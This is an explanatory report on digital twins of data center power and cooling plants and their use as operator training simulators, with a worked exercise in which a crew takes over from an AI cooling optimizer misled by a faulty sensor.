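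These engineers work for Cadence, which sells the software, and they designed the network for capacity planning. When they compared four cabinets as places for a new load, the network predicted peak temperatures 1.8°C to 3.3°C too low but ranked the cabinets correctly. A planner can choose a cabinet from that ranking, but an error of that size could make an operator with 6°C to spare badly misjudge the time left.

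A surrogate is also least reliable in conditions that its training data didn't cover. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*, Brewer, Wojda and colleagues (2024) note that models learned from measurements interpolate but often extrapolate poorly. Engineers would have to run many simulations of a room with its fans stopped before a surrogate could predict how such a room behaves.

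System models leave out the detail inside a room. They represent the plant as a network of pumps, pipes, tanks and heat exchangers, each with one or a few temperatures. Suppose a volume of coolant has heat capacity *C* and temperature *T*. If it receives heat *P* while coolant flows in at a rate *ṁ* and a temperature *T*in, then

*C*·d*T*/d*t* = *ṁc*(*T*in − *T*) + *P*

where *c* is the specific heat of the coolant. Similar equations relate flow to pressure, and the computer solves them all together. Brewer and colleagues wrote theirs in Modelica, an open-source language in which the engineer states the equations and the software works out how to solve them. Their twin of a large supercomputer, with its cooling plant, gets through 24 hours of operation in about nine minutes, or 160 times faster than real time.

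Electrical network models compute voltages, currents and power between the grid connection and the racks. The simplest calculation, called load flow, finds the voltages at which the power entering each point equals the power leaving it. An ordinary computer can usually do this for one site in seconds, which shows whether one of two transformers could carry the load if the other failed. Dynamic simulations add changes over time, such as a generator slowing down when it picks up load. O'Brien describes software from AVEVA, an industrial software company owned by Schneider Electric, that analyzes the power use of AI chips every half-cycle of the supply, which is every 10 milliseconds on a 50 Hz grid. It is meant to find the power swings that occur when thousands of chips change tasks together.

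| Model | What it computes | Speed | Main weakness for rehearsing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFD | Temperature, speed and pressure throughout a space | Minutes to hours per run | Too slow to respond to a trainee |
| Surrogate | Selected results, such as inlet temperatures | Milliseconds | Unreliable outside its training cases |
| System model | Flow, pressure and temperature around the cooling loops | Much faster than real time | No hot spots within a room |
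| Electrical network | Voltage, current and power | Seconds for a load flow, longer for fast dynamics | No heat or coolant |

Rehearsing a grid failure requires several of these models at once. The electrical model has to simulate the pumps stopping, the system model has to simulate the water warming, and a surrogate could then estimate the temperature at each rack. Brewer and colleagues joined their power and cooling models through the Functional Mock-up Interface, a standard that lets one program run a model from another. The models also need to exchange events at the right time. Their cooling model advances in steps of 15 seconds, while a voltage dip that trips a pump may last a tenth of a second. The electrical model would therefore have to report that the pump has stopped, since the voltage could be back to normal by the next step.

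### Inside NVIDIA's Omniverse DSX Blueprint

The Omniverse DSX Blueprint is a package of software and sample data for developers building digital twins of AI data centers. It uses OpenUSD, a format for 3D scenes developed by the film studio Pixar. Talib explains that a shared format lets architects, engineers and operators work from the same model. A scene can record a pump's location and properties, but other software is needed to calculate the flow through it.

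SimReady assets are equipment models for such scenes. Equipment makers supply them with consistent mechanical, electrical and thermal properties, so they behave correctly in a simulation as well as look right. Vertiv and Schneider Electric provided models of their power and cooling units, according to I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Omniverse Physical AI Operating System Expands to More Industries and Partners*. According to the same article, the first two companies to integrate their simulation programs into the blueprint were Cadence, whose Reality platform calculates air and liquid flow, and ETAP, a Schneider company whose software simulates the electrical network. AVEVA (2026) announced in March that it was adding its engineering and operations software.

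The released blueprint includes less than its list of partners suggests. According to NVIDIA, it contains the geometry of a 50-acre site, a web application, sample rack configurations, a CFD simulation of a hot aisle and a simulation of electrical loads. To run the electrical simulation, the user picks a scenario, such as a power failure, and presses a button. Equipment turns red if it has power, green if it has none and purple if it is overloaded. A table gives the figures, and a status line shows whether the scenario passed or failed. In a separate simulation, the user increases the computing load and watches the effect on the power and cooling equipment and on the air in the hot aisle.

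NVIDIA's glossary also defines CDU failure and chiller failure, but its walkthrough doesn't describe a test of either. The walkthrough also doesn't describe any way to close a breaker or start a generator while the power-failure test is running. A designer can use the test to learn whether the power system would withstand the failure, but it gives an operator no actions to practice.

Much of the rest has only been announced. NVIDIA advertises predictive maintenance, AI agents that help run the site, and automatic responses to grid conditions. Talib judged in January that these control functions remained part of a software blueprint, and called DSX "an early-stage architectural concept". NVIDIA labels the sample dataset as intended for demonstration, not production use.

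Before anyone installs components, Switch, which builds and runs data centers, uses the shared model to find any that would collide. The company says teams can also walk through operational processes in the model. That could teach an operator where a valve is and whether there is room to reach it, even if the model doesn't simulate water.

### Sines and SmartRun

A pilot in Portugal applies the blueprint to a working site. Start Campus is developing a campus at Sines with a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, where the cloud company Nscale runs AI computers in the SIN01 data center. The two companies are working with Schneider Electric and AVEVA on what they call an Immersive Twin. According to the Italian trade site Innovation Post, AVEVA contributes process simulation and software for managing engineering and operating data, while ETAP simulates the electrical system.

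In one published example, the twin holds the computing load constant and simulates a range of coolant temperatures to find settings that use less energy without overheating the equipment. Start Campus's chief executive also wants to use it to see how denser racks would affect the power supply and liquid cooling before he agrees a design with a customer. Both uses compare one settled state of the plant with another, so neither requires the twin to follow a failure as it develops. AVEVA's developers had a first working version after six months, but the companies have not published any measured savings.

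Vertiv's twin of SmartRun, its infrastructure platform for AI sites, may come closer, because it models the controls together with power and cooling. The Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune reported in 2026 that Vertiv had introduced the twin as "production-grade" and integrated it with Omniverse DSX. Vertiv offers it for planning and validating a site before deployment, and expects it to reduce design changes and integration problems. Operators could practise on such a model only if its controls followed the same logic as the installed plant's, including the delays and interlocks that matter in a failure.

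### ExaDigiT and the Frontier supercomputer

The ExaDigiT twin is much better documented. Brewer and colleagues built it at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to model Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer that has drawn up to 27.4 MW. They began by asking engineers what they would use a twin for. The requests included:

- tracing where energy goes, job by job
- testing whether the cooling plant could also serve a second supercomputer
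- investigating past temperature problems and faults in the cooling loops
- getting early warning that chips are about to throttle
- relating the weather to chip temperatures
- detecting blockages from biological growth in the coolant
- studying cyberattacks on the control system
- finding congestion in the computer network

Training operators isn't on the published list, although a blocked coolant passage or an attack on the controls would make a good exercise.

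In ExaDigiT, one module first assigns computing jobs to Frontier's 9,472 nodes, each of which has one central processor and four graphics processors, and calculates each node's power every second. A node draws about 2.7 kW at full load. The module adds the losses in the power converters and sends the racks' heat output to the cooling model every 15 seconds. The cooling model also needs the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, a measure of how far evaporation can cool the water. It returns 317 values, including flows, pressures, temperatures and pump speeds, which users can see on a dashboard or through an augmented-reality headset.

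The cooling model includes much of the real control logic. When a large job heats the coolant at one CDU, a valve lets in more water from the main loop. The main pumps speed up to supply it, and another pump starts if the running ones are working too hard. Changes in water temperature and pressure bring more cooling towers into use. An operator could use such a model to see how a disturbance at one rack affects equipment in another building.

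Three limits of the model would matter in training. The modeled control logic begins only after the plant has finished starting up, so trainees couldn't practice a restart. The model also assumes that both pumps in every CDU run at the same speed, so trainees couldn't practice responding to the failure of one pump. The temperature of the coolant going to the racks fluctuated more in the model than in the real plant. An operator would watch that temperature closely, and a trainee could mistake the extra fluctuation for a fault.

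Brewer and colleagues checked the cooling model against about 24 hours of measurements from April 2024. It predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power used for computing, to within 1.4%. A model can predict PUE this closely and still be far off on cooling power. For example, if cooling adds 5% to the computing power, PUE is 1.05, and a model that got the cooling power wrong by a quarter would still predict PUE to within 1.4%. The comparisons of individual flows, temperatures and pressures are more informative, and in most of them the model followed the plant's response to changes in computing load well.

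The team also replayed 183 days of Frontier's records and used the twin to test changes. Switching the power supply to direct current, for example, raised the calculated electrical efficiency from 93.3% to 97.3%, which would save about $542,000 a year. A twin is already useful for questions like this, because testing the change on the real supercomputer would require rewiring it.

### Why a steady-state twin cannot rehearse a failure

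A second twin of Frontier's cooling plant makes a useful comparison. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, built it for steady-state optimization, which means finding the cheapest settings for a plant that has settled down. If the temperature in the earlier equation for a volume of coolant has stopped changing, d*T*/d*t* is zero, and the equation becomes

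*T* = *T*in + *P*/(*ṁc*)

Jadhav and Liu use this formula to calculate the temperature of the returning water. The formula does not include heat capacity or time. Over a year of records, its predictions for each branch of the plant were typically off by 0.6°C to 0.9°C.

When the pumps stop, *ṁ* falls to zero and the formula gives an infinite temperature immediately. The full equation reduces to d*T*/d*t* = *P*/*C*, the heat balance that gives the time available.

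A partial failure is less obvious, because the steady-state formula still gives a sensible answer. Suppose water enters at 25°C and leaves at 35°C, and a fault cuts the flow in half. The formula correctly predicts that the water will eventually leave at 45°C. According to the full equation, it approaches that temperature along the curve

*T*(*t*) = 45 − 10·e^(−*t*/*τ*), with *τ* = *C*/(*ṁc*)

If the operators must act before the temperature reaches 42°C, they have about 1.2*τ*, where *τ* is the plant's time constant. That is about 2.4 minutes in a plant with a time constant of two minutes, and 12 minutes in one with a time constant of ten. The steady-state twin gives the same result for both plants.

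The data have the same limitation. Jadhav and Liu used 47,186 records taken at 10-minute intervals during 2023, after removing maintenance shutdowns, sensor faults and physically inconsistent readings. This is reasonable for an energy study, but a 12-minute chiller restart would fill only one or two records, and the filtering might well have removed them.

The optimizer cut the calculated energy use of the pumps and cooling towers by 27.8%, even with limits on how fast the settings could change. It reduced the average flow from 257 to 189 kg per second and raised the average supply temperature from 20.1°C to 22.6°C. In a sample week in July, the return water stayed near 42°C, which is 3°C below the equipment limit. The twin can calculate the energy savings, but not how long the water would take to warm by those 3°C after a pump failure. Operators would need a second model to learn how much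 the new settings shorten that time.

A model for rehearsing failures also needs the control logic, because the controls keep acting while the plant is failing. For example, if a chiller stops for 12 minutes and the water runs 5 K too warm, the integral term in the PID controller that opens the chilled-water valve accumulates 3,600 kelvin-seconds of error. When cold water returns, that stored error can hold the valve open well after the temperature is back to normal, so the loop overshoots. Many controllers stop accumulating error once the valve is fully open, so whether the trainee has to deal with an overshoot depends on whether this particular controller does so.

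The same applies to the timer that delays a standby pump and the interlock that blocks a chiller until it detects flow. Jadhav and Liu's optimizer sets flow and temperature directly, so their model doesn't need any of these parts.

Li and colleagues at Cadence write that the company's Reality design software can simulate an infrastructure failure as it develops and also models control systems. O'Brien gives the example of simulating a liquid cooling failure to decide how large a buffer tank should be. A designer can wait for the result before changing the tank, but an operator in training has to be able to intervene partway through and see the consequences at the speed of the real plant.

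### Training AI controllers in a twin

Zhang and colleagues published unusually specific accuracy figures for their DCVerse twin. After calibration, its average error was 1.58% for the total cooling load and 1.86% for the power of the whole cooling plant. Errors for individual quantities ranged from 0.50% for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.89% for pump power. All are mean absolute percentage errors, which for *N* records means

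(100%/*N*)·Σᵢ |*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ| / *y*ᵢ

Zhang and colleagues calibrated the twin with historical data from the site and report no measurements from a failure, so the figures show how well the twin fits ordinary operation. They also warn that records from routine, rule-based control cover only a limited range of what a plant can do.

A twin's accuracy during failures needs a separate test, because an annual average would hide a bad result even if the records included a failure. If the twin were wrong by 100% throughout a 17-minute recovery from a grid failure, its average error for the year would rise by only about 0.003 percentage points, since a year has 525,600 minutes.

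A good fit to ordinary operation matters more for the twin's actual purpose, which is training AI controllers. Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score well. A live plant is poorly suited to this because it responds slowly and a bad action could overheat the servers. In the twin, the software can try thousands of settings without harming anything. The score favors low energy use and penalizes settings that take the air entering the servers outside 18°C to 27°C or the humidity outside 30% to 60%.

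The team trained controllers with several algorithms and settings, then discarded those that used too much energy or broke the limits. The best controller adjusted both the air handlers and the chilled-water temperature and used 4.09% less energy than control by conventional rules. A controller that adjusted only the air handlers saved 3.08%. These savings were calculated in the twin and don't yet show what the real plant would save.

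The better controller slowed the fans and set the water colder. The chillers used more power, but the fans and pumps saved more than the chillers added. Energy-saving software tends to run the water warmer, so this is an exception, and the colder water would leave operators some extra time after a chiller failure. They would have to check the settings to know this, because the energy figure alone doesn't show whether that time has grown or shrunk.

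For live use, Zhang and colleagues propose testing each action in the twin before sending it to the plant. An expert could then approve the action, change it or choose a more cautious one. This keeps a person involved, but the expert and the software would rely on the same forecast. If a pump has failed in a way the twin doesn't represent, the forecast may wrongly show that the action is safe. The expert would need some independent knowledge of the plant to notice the error.

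### What twins are used for, and by how many

Digital twins are currently used mostly for design, capacity planning and AI control. Li and colleagues' tool for placing servers is one example. O'Brien reports another, in which Cadence and the engineering firm NV5 used a twin to study racks of about 150 kW with coolant at 45°C, the highest temperature that NVIDIA formally supports. Such a study can show that the chips stay within their limits in normal operation, but warmer coolant leaves less time before they overheat if the flow stops.

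Talib judged in January 2026 that most operators did not use digital twins. Six months later, O'Brien wrote that few used even engineering simulations in their daily work. He attributed this to their cost and complexity, and to their unclear value in buildings that changed little for long periods. Computing costs have since fallen sharply, but he still expects DSX to be uneconomic for most operators and a poor fit for sites with mixed equipment.

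TechRadar's *Digital twins will create a new blueprint for data center design*, an opinion piece by an executive at the technology company GlobalLogic, gives a higher figure of 42% for the share of data center decision-makers who use digital twins. It doesn't name a survey, but the number almost certainly comes from Cadence's *Decision-Makers Say Digital Twins Are a Game Changer for Data Center Innovation* (2025), which has the same figure. Cadence, which sells digital twins, commissioned the research firm Sapio to question 400 IT, facility and business decision-makers in companies with at least 200 employees.

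The 42% figure is technically compatible with Talib's "most" but hard to reconcile with O'Brien's "few". The most likely explanation is that the respondents used a broader definition. Cadence didn't specify in its summary what counted as a digital twin, and a business manager might reasonably include a CFD model that consultants made before the building opened. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many companies believe they have a digital twin than of how many operators could use one to follow their plant through a failure.

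## From model to training simulator

To turn a digital twin that can model how a failure unfolds into a training simulator, engineers have to add controls for the trainee and tools that let the instructor trigger a failure, pause the simulation and review the trainee's actions.

### What a model needs before people can train on it

Some courses already teach building controls on bench boards, which have real sensors and controllers but no building attached. Kang, Velazquez and Kane (2024), in *Building Operations Emulator*, write that these boards are good practice for technicians who have to connect a thermostat or troubleshoot an actuator, the motor that moves a valve or damper. The boards teach less about running a building, because nothing warms up when the trainee closes a valve. An engineering twin does calculate that warming, but it has no controls for the trainee to operate.

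The operators' own screens are the obvious starting point for a training simulator. Schneider Electric's *Operator Training Simulation (IEC)* (2023) describes a setup in which each trainee works on a backup copy of the site's electrical control system, with its actual graphics, while a simulation engine from ETAP stands in for the switchgear. Trainees learn where each breaker appears on the site's own diagram, which they couldn't learn from a generic screen.

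The simulator needs the control logic that runs behind the screens. Engineers can rewrite this logic as part of the model, but the copy will include any mistakes they make and miss later changes at the site. They can also run the control program itself on an ordinary computer, or connect the real controllers to the simulation, which is usually called *hardware in the loop*. *Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022) describes real controllers for a chiller, an air handler and air terminal boxes that receive temperatures from a simulated building. Using real controllers keeps their actual timers and oddities, but it makes the exercise harder to pause, because a timer inside a real chiller controller keeps counting when the simulation stops.

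Such oddities can matter a great deal in a failure. OPAL-RT, which makes real-time simulators, gives the example of a breaker contact that reports the wrong position for two seconds during a transfer to backup power. That is long enough to hold the control sequence in the wrong branch and block the next command, a problem that a model with ideal breakers would not reproduce.

The simulation also has to advance in steps short enough to show the failure developing. Kang and colleagues built their emulator on EnergyPlus, with steps of one minute to one hour. Those steps suit their exercise, in which the trainee cools an office early to reduce its power use at peak hours, but a liquid-cooled chip could overheat between one step and the next.

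Instructors need to pause the exercise, change its speed and save the state of the plant. A recording shows trainees what they did, while a saved state lets them return to, for example, the twelfth minute and make a different decision. To restart from that point, the simulator has to restore everything, including the accumulated error in each PID loop and the time left on each timer.

A record of actions has to show the order of events reliably. In Schneider Electric's arrangement, one computer timestamps the trainee's actions and another timestamps the simulated equipment's responses. The company recommends an accuracy of one millisecond for both. If the clocks were out of sync, a report could show a breaker opening before the trainee gave the command.

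Scoring is harder, because a trainee can keep the hall cool by luck. *Scenario-Based Virtual Plant Training Assures Emergency Response Competence*, a paper on an oil and gas simulator, criticizes ordinary drills for emphasizing compliance with procedure over objective assurance that people can respond. The control-room actions it lists as important in the first minutes of an emergency include acknowledging alarms, diagnosing the condition, starting protective actions and escalating when necessary. A log can record most of these actions, but not what the trainee thought was wrong. The instructor has to ask, preferably while the exercise is frozen and before the trainee learns the outcome.

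### One command through the Berkeley simulator

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California has built a simulator with most of these parts for ordinary buildings, in partnership with the BEST Center, which works with community colleges on building technology. As Liu, Paul and colleagues explain in *A Flight Simulator for Buildings* (2026), the team first taught in a physical test building but turned to simulation because only a few people at a time could practice troubleshooting on the building's single air handler.

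The simulated buildings come from BOPTEST, an open-source collection that researchers use to compare control software. The trainee uses BASview3, a commercial building management system screen. For example, a trainee who finds one zone of an office too warm might lower its cooling setpoint from 24°C to 22°C.

The screen sends the change in a BACnet message, as it would in a real building. BACnet, a widely used protocol for building controls, gives every device a number and treats each temperature, setpoint or valve position as an object that other devices can read or write.

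In the simulator, the message goes to a program that appears on the network as a controller, in place of a real one. *Reference Test Case Development*, a guide from IBPSA, the international building simulation association behind BOPTEST, matches each measurement in the model to a BACnet input and each command to a BACnet output. The program looks up the setpoint and passes the new value to BOPTEST. The model works in kelvin, so 22°C has to arrive as 295.15.

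Inside the model, a small block sits between the building's own control logic and whatever receives its signal. The block takes a value *u* and an on/off switch *a* from outside, and passes on

*y* = *u* if *a* = 1, or *y* = *u*₀ if *a* = 0

where *u*₀ is the value from the building's own logic. The switch is off by default, so the simulated building runs automatically until somebody takes over a signal. The trainee's command turns the switch on and sets *u* to 295.15.

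BOPTEST then advances the simulation by one step. The zone's control loop compares the temperature with the new setpoint and opens the air damper, and the zone starts to cool. A second type of block reads the temperature from the model. The program copies it to the matching BACnet object, and the screen adds it to the trend graph. If each step covers five seconds and the program requests one every five seconds, the trainee waits as long for the room to cool as they would in a real building.

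Turning the switch off returns the signal to the building's own logic. The same mechanism lets a trainee take over at different levels. The trainee can change a setpoint and leave the rest to the control loop, or take over from the loop and set the damper position directly. IBPSA requires every building in the collection to let outside software command all its actuators, so a trainee can always operate them manually.

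### The instructor's side

The instructor uses a separate program, the Scenario Manager, to choose the building, weather and starting time, and to insert faults such as a stuck valve or a badly tuned PID loop. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a damper sticks fully open at 6 p.m. and the zone temperature drops quickly on the trainee's graph. The instructor can reset the trainee's commands and call up BOPTEST's figures for energy use and comfort. Paul, Zanetti and colleagues (2025) divide a session into setup, exercise and review. Because the building is software, each trainee can have a separate copy with the same fault, and the class can compare solutions afterward.

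Sensor faults take more care to simulate than stuck valves. If the instructor's program changed a temperature on its way to the screen, the trainee would see the wrong value while the model's control logic still used the right one, whereas in a real plant both would usually be wrong. The error therefore has to be introduced inside the model, before anything uses the reading. Fault simulation was still under discussion in October 2025, when a researcher told a BOPTEST developers' meeting that he wanted to simulate sensors and components breaking, and a colleague pointed him to earlier work on modeling faults (meeting minutes, IBPSA, 2025).

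BOPTEST doesn't yet include a data center. *BOPTEST Overview and Status* (Blum, 2025) lists eight public buildings, the largest with ten zones, and IBPSA (2025) reports that a large office followed in November. But in *Model-based data center cooling controls comparative co-design*, Grahovac, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) simulated a data center's chilled-water plant together with its control sequences. They used Modelica, the language of the BOPTEST models, so a data center version looks feasible.

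### The 2025 pilot

In spring 2025, the Berkeley team used the simulator in a 25-hour online course for technicians, BMS operators, energy managers and others who run school buildings across the United States. Of the 31 people who registered, 26 finished. The course took five Fridays, and in each of the last four weeks participants spent two hours on hands-on exercises in the simulator, for a total of eight hours.

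The participants worked on a small, single-story office in Chicago with five zones. One exercise began with a temperature alarm, which they had to explain using only what a building management system normally provides, such as floor plans, alarm logs, setpoints and trend graphs. The equipment was sound, but someone had manually overridden a setpoint, which disrupted the normal sequence of operations. The participants corrected the setpoint, then downloaded the building's power records and compared its energy use before and after the correction.

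On feedback forms, participants praised the simulator's realism and the freedom to try things without disturbing anyone. Facilitators observed that participants became more systematic about alarms and better at telling control problems from mechanical ones. Liu and colleagues say the pilot validated the platform, and it did show that staff at scattered sites can practice on a realistic BMS without travelling.

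This feedback is weak evidence that participants became better operators. The pilot had no control group, and Liu and colleagues report no test scores from before and after the course, so participants might have learned as much from a lecture with good screenshots. The facilitators were judging a course they had helped to run. Participants also said the skills would transfer to their jobs, but they filled in the forms at the end of the course, before they could try the skills at work.

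Most of the exercises taught people to navigate the screens, with a little control logic, fault-finding and energy analysis. The pilot did not cover the interaction between air and water systems, which an operator would need to understand during a chiller failure. Participants asked for an undo or reset function and a log of their actions, and Berkeley plans to add both. Until it adds the log, an instructor will find it hard to show a trainee exactly which action made a fault worse.

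### What companies sell

Most simulators that data center operators can buy cover electrical equipment. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Russelectric, A Siemens Business, Offers Customized Switchgear Simulators*, a reprinted company announcement, describes two versions of Russelectric's switchgear simulator. On the basic version, trainees rehearse automatic operation, diagnose failures of the utility, generators or breakers, and see the effects of changing a time delay or power setting in the PLC. The advanced version adds hard-wired controls and interlock circuits for manual operation, so a crew preparing for a PLC failure would need that version.

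ETAP's *Operator Training Simulator* covers the wider electrical network. Trainees can synchronize generators, disconnect load, start large motors and restore power to a dead site. The software simulates relays, interlocks, voltage regulators and engine governors, so the network responds dynamically to the trainee's actions. Instructors can prepare disturbances in advance or add them during the exercise, and can play back the trainee's actions afterward. ETAP suggests using the results to certify operators. It made training screens for the oil company ADNOC that match the company's existing screens, according to ETAP's *Learn how ADNOC uses a digital twin and operator training*.

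ETAP also has a data center customer, which it describes only as a major Emirati telecommunications and cloud provider. The project called for a single system to monitor the electrical network and train operators. The customer's staff can reconstruct a real disturbance and replay it as an exercise. In a testimonial, a manager at AG Engineering, the firm that selected ETAP for the project, praises the system's visibility and reliability but does not mention training results.

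OPAL-RT's real-time simulators run fast enough to exchange signals with actual controllers. The company mainly promotes them for commissioning, the testing engineers do before a site opens. In a separate article, OPAL-RT suggests new operators could use a twin to practice isolating a breaker or responding to a loss of chilled water.

Virtual-reality courses concentrate on equipment. Construction Owners' *Interplay Learning Expands Data Center Training* (2026) reports the June launch of a course catalog for maintenance technicians. Interplay Learning's *Technical Training Built for Data Center Operations* (2026) lists courses on chillers, pumps, variable-speed drives, power distribution and PLC maintenance. EON Reality's courses cover emergencies in more depth. *Cooling System Malfunction & Thermal Runaway Response* teaches technicians to diagnose cooling faults in dense AI halls, and *Cooling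 Water System Failure Response* ends with a certificate and timestamped scores. Such courses may help a trainee recognize a pump's control panel, but they don't teach a particular site's sequence of operations.

| Simulator | Models the customer's own site? | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Russelectric | Yes, its Russelectric switchgear | None offered |
| ETAP | Yes, its electrical network | A testimonial, no measurements |
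| OPAL-RT | It can, if engineers build the model | None offered for operator training |
| Interplay Learning | No, a standard catalog | Customers' own reports |
| EON Reality | No, standard courses | Scores within the course |
| Berkeley platform | No, sample buildings | Feedback forms and facilitators' observations |

Only Interplay reports percentages. Between 85% and 92% of its customers reported each of three benefits: better troubleshooting, faster training, and either business growth or lower costs. These are customers' opinions of a product they had chosen, and they weren't compared with those of people who trained another way. A buyer can therefore use the table to compare what each simulator lets trainees practice, but not how well it works. Other industries have tested more thoroughly whether practice carries over to real equipment.

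### A takeover exercise from start to debrief

None of these products comes with a published exercise in taking over from an AI cooling controller. The exercise below uses an invented plant with round numbers.

The computers produce 3 MW of heat. Two chillers, each able to remove 2.5 MW, cool a loop that holds 60 cubic meters of water, and one variable-speed pump circulates the water. Every five minutes an optimizer chooses the supply water temperature, the pump speed and the number of chillers. It has been setting the supply temperature to 20°C, while the BMS rules would set it to 18°C. The servers overheat if the supply water rises above 24°C.

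A chiller trips if its flow falls below 50 kg per second, and the plant has no bypass to keep the flow up. After a chiller stops, a timer keeps it off for 25 minutes to protect its motor.

The plant needs a water flow of 119 kg per second to remove 3 MW if the water warms by 6 K through the hall. The pump delivers this flow at 40 Hz.

The instructor first makes the return-water sensor read 2 K too low. The optimizer receives a temperature rise of 4 K and calculates a load of 2 MW. One chiller can handle that, so the optimizer stops chiller 2 to save energy. It also slows the pump until the measured rise is back to 6 K. The true rise is then 8 K, and the flow is down to 90 kg per second.

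At first, the temperatures on the screen look just as they did before the fault, and stopping a spare chiller doesn't set off an alarm. But chiller 1 can remove only 2.5 MW of the 3 MW, so the water warms by 0.12 K a minute. A crew that does well might proceed like this:

| Minute | What the plant does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chiller 2 stops and the pump slows to 30 Hz. | Sees nothing unusual |
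| 17 | The supply water reaches 22°C and sets off an alarm. | Compares the calculated cooling load with the power meters |
| 19 | The BMS takes over and calls for chiller 2, but the timer blocks it. | Leaves AI control |
| 22 | The flow rises to 119 kg per second. | Switches the pump to hand and raises it to 40 Hz in small steps |
| 25 | The timer runs out and chiller 2's valve opens. The water is at 23.0°C. | Checks the flow through both chillers |
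| 30 | Chiller 2 starts to cool. The water peaks at 23.6°C. | Watches for a second trip |
| 42 | The water is back at 18°C. | Keeps the pump in hand and reports the sensor |

The decisive clue comes at minute 17, when the plant calculates a cooling load of 2.25 MW from the slower flow and the false temperature rise, but the meters show the computers drawing 3 MW. That power becomes heat, so one of the readings must be wrong.

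Leaving AI control isn't enough, because the BMS sets the pump speed from the same faulty sensor. If the crew does nothing else, the BMS opens chiller 2's valve at minute 25 with the pump still delivering 90 kg per second. Each chiller then gets 45 kg per second, and chiller 1 trips as well. With no cooling, the water warms by 0.72 K a minute and passes 24°C in less than a minute and a half. A trainee who makes this mistake in the simulator will probably remember to check which sensors the BMS shares with the optimizer.

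To run the pump by hand, the trainee raises the speed a few hertz at a time and lets the flow and pressure settle after each step. Even after the temperature recovers, the pump has to stay in manual until a technician replaces the sensor. If someone returns it to automatic before then, it will slow down and trip both chillers, so the crew has to tell the next shift to leave it in manual.

The instructor should accept other good answers. For example, if the crew can get the computing load cut by a sixth at minute 17, chiller 1 can handle the rest and the water stops warming. That would be safer than hand operation if the request takes five minutes but riskier if it takes 20, so the crew should know how long it takes at their site.

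For the debrief, the instructor can take several measures from the log:

- when someone first questioned the cooling load
- whether the crew left AI control before adjusting the pump
- whether the flow was high enough when chiller 2's valve opened
- how often the trainee reversed the pump speed
- how warm the water became

The log looks the same whether a crew understood the fault or always speeds up the pump when the water is warm. To tell which, the instructor can freeze the exercise at minute 17 and ask each person to write down what is wrong. The crew can then repeat the exercise with a healthy sensor and a chiller 2 that has really failed. Speeding up the pump won't bring chiller 2 back in that version, so a crew that has only memorized the first answer will lose time.

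### Why the AI controller has to be in the simulation

An instructor could imitate the optimizer with a script that stops chiller 2 and slows the pump, but the script would work only until the trainee did something unexpected. Suppose the trainee speeds up the pump at minute 17 while the optimizer is still in control. One optimizer might slow it down again at its next cycle because the measured temperature rise has fallen. Another might reject its own forecast and return control to the BMS, much as Google's system discards actions in which it has low confidence. The trainee has to learn what the software at this site does. If it would reverse a manual change, the operator has to leave AI control before adjusting the pump.

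A simulator that included the BMS without the optimizer would produce a different failure from the same sensor error. The BMS in this example keeps both chillers running while the pump slows, so they trip on low flow within minutes and set off an alarm. The optimizer instead stops chiller 2 as a routine saving, and the first alarm comes 17 minutes later. A crew trained only with the BMS would expect a low-flow alarm, which does not sound when the optimizer is running.

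The optimizer's warmer water also leaves the crew less time. With the same 0.5 MW shortfall, water starting at 20°C reaches 24°C in about 34 minutes, compared with 50 minutes from the BMS's 18°C. In *Data Center Chiller Setpoint Optimization Using AI and Physics-Based Simulation*, Shanmugam (2026) notes that an economizer, which uses cool outdoor conditions to do some of the chillers' work, gives a plant another reason to run warm. Shanmugam adds that a single simulation may not show how much running warm reduces the margin.

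A faithful copy of the controller would work as well as the original. It needs the same software version, operating limits and behavior on exit. Exit behavior matters because a controller that holds its last commands leaves the plant in a different state for the BMS than one that restores default settings. Engineers could test the copy by feeding it the site's recorded sensor readings and comparing its commands with those the real controller sent. A 30-day record at five-minute intervals contains 8,640 decisions. Most of these come from normal operation, so the engineers should also give both versions false readings like the one in the exercise. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor retrained the controller.

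None of the companies above describes its training simulator as including an autonomous cooling controller. The nearest plan is for NVIDIA's Omniverse twin. According to Uptime Institute (2026), its future simulations will consider Phaidra's AI cooling, but to predict how AI workloads affect power and cooling, not to train operators. BOPTEST may be closer in practice. Blum reports that developers already use it to test reinforcement learning controllers, and the Berkeley simulator connects a BMS screen to the same simulated buildings. A trainee and an AI controller could therefore share one simulated plant, though the 2025 pilot did not try this.

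## Whether simulator practice carries over to the real plant

Trainees' expectations are a poor guide to whether practice carries over to the job. *Measurement of Effectiveness for Training Simulations* (2013) cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which trainees' ratings of their training did not correlate strongly with their later job performance. People who finished the Berkeley pilot expected to use their new skills at work, but finding out whether practice carries over requires measuring performance on the real equipment.

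### Measuring transfer

Suppose two groups practice on real equipment until they reach a set standard. The group without simulator training needs *Y*c hours. The other group spends *X* hours in a simulator first and then needs *Y*x hours. Percent transfer is the share of real practice that the simulator saved:

(*Y*c − *Y*x)/*Y*c × 100%

The transfer effectiveness ratio is the real practice saved per hour in the simulator:

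(*Y*c − *Y*x)/*X*

If five simulator hours cut practice on the real equipment from 10 hours to 7, percent transfer is 30% and the ratio is 0.6, so each simulator hour saved 36 minutes of real practice. If the trainees had needed 50 simulator hours to save the same three hours, percent transfer would still be 30%, but the ratio would be only 0.06.

Both measures can be negative. If the simulator group needed 11 hours instead of 10, percent transfer would be −10% and the ratio −0.2. This is called negative transfer, and it usually means that the trainees learned a habit in the simulator that they had to unlearn.

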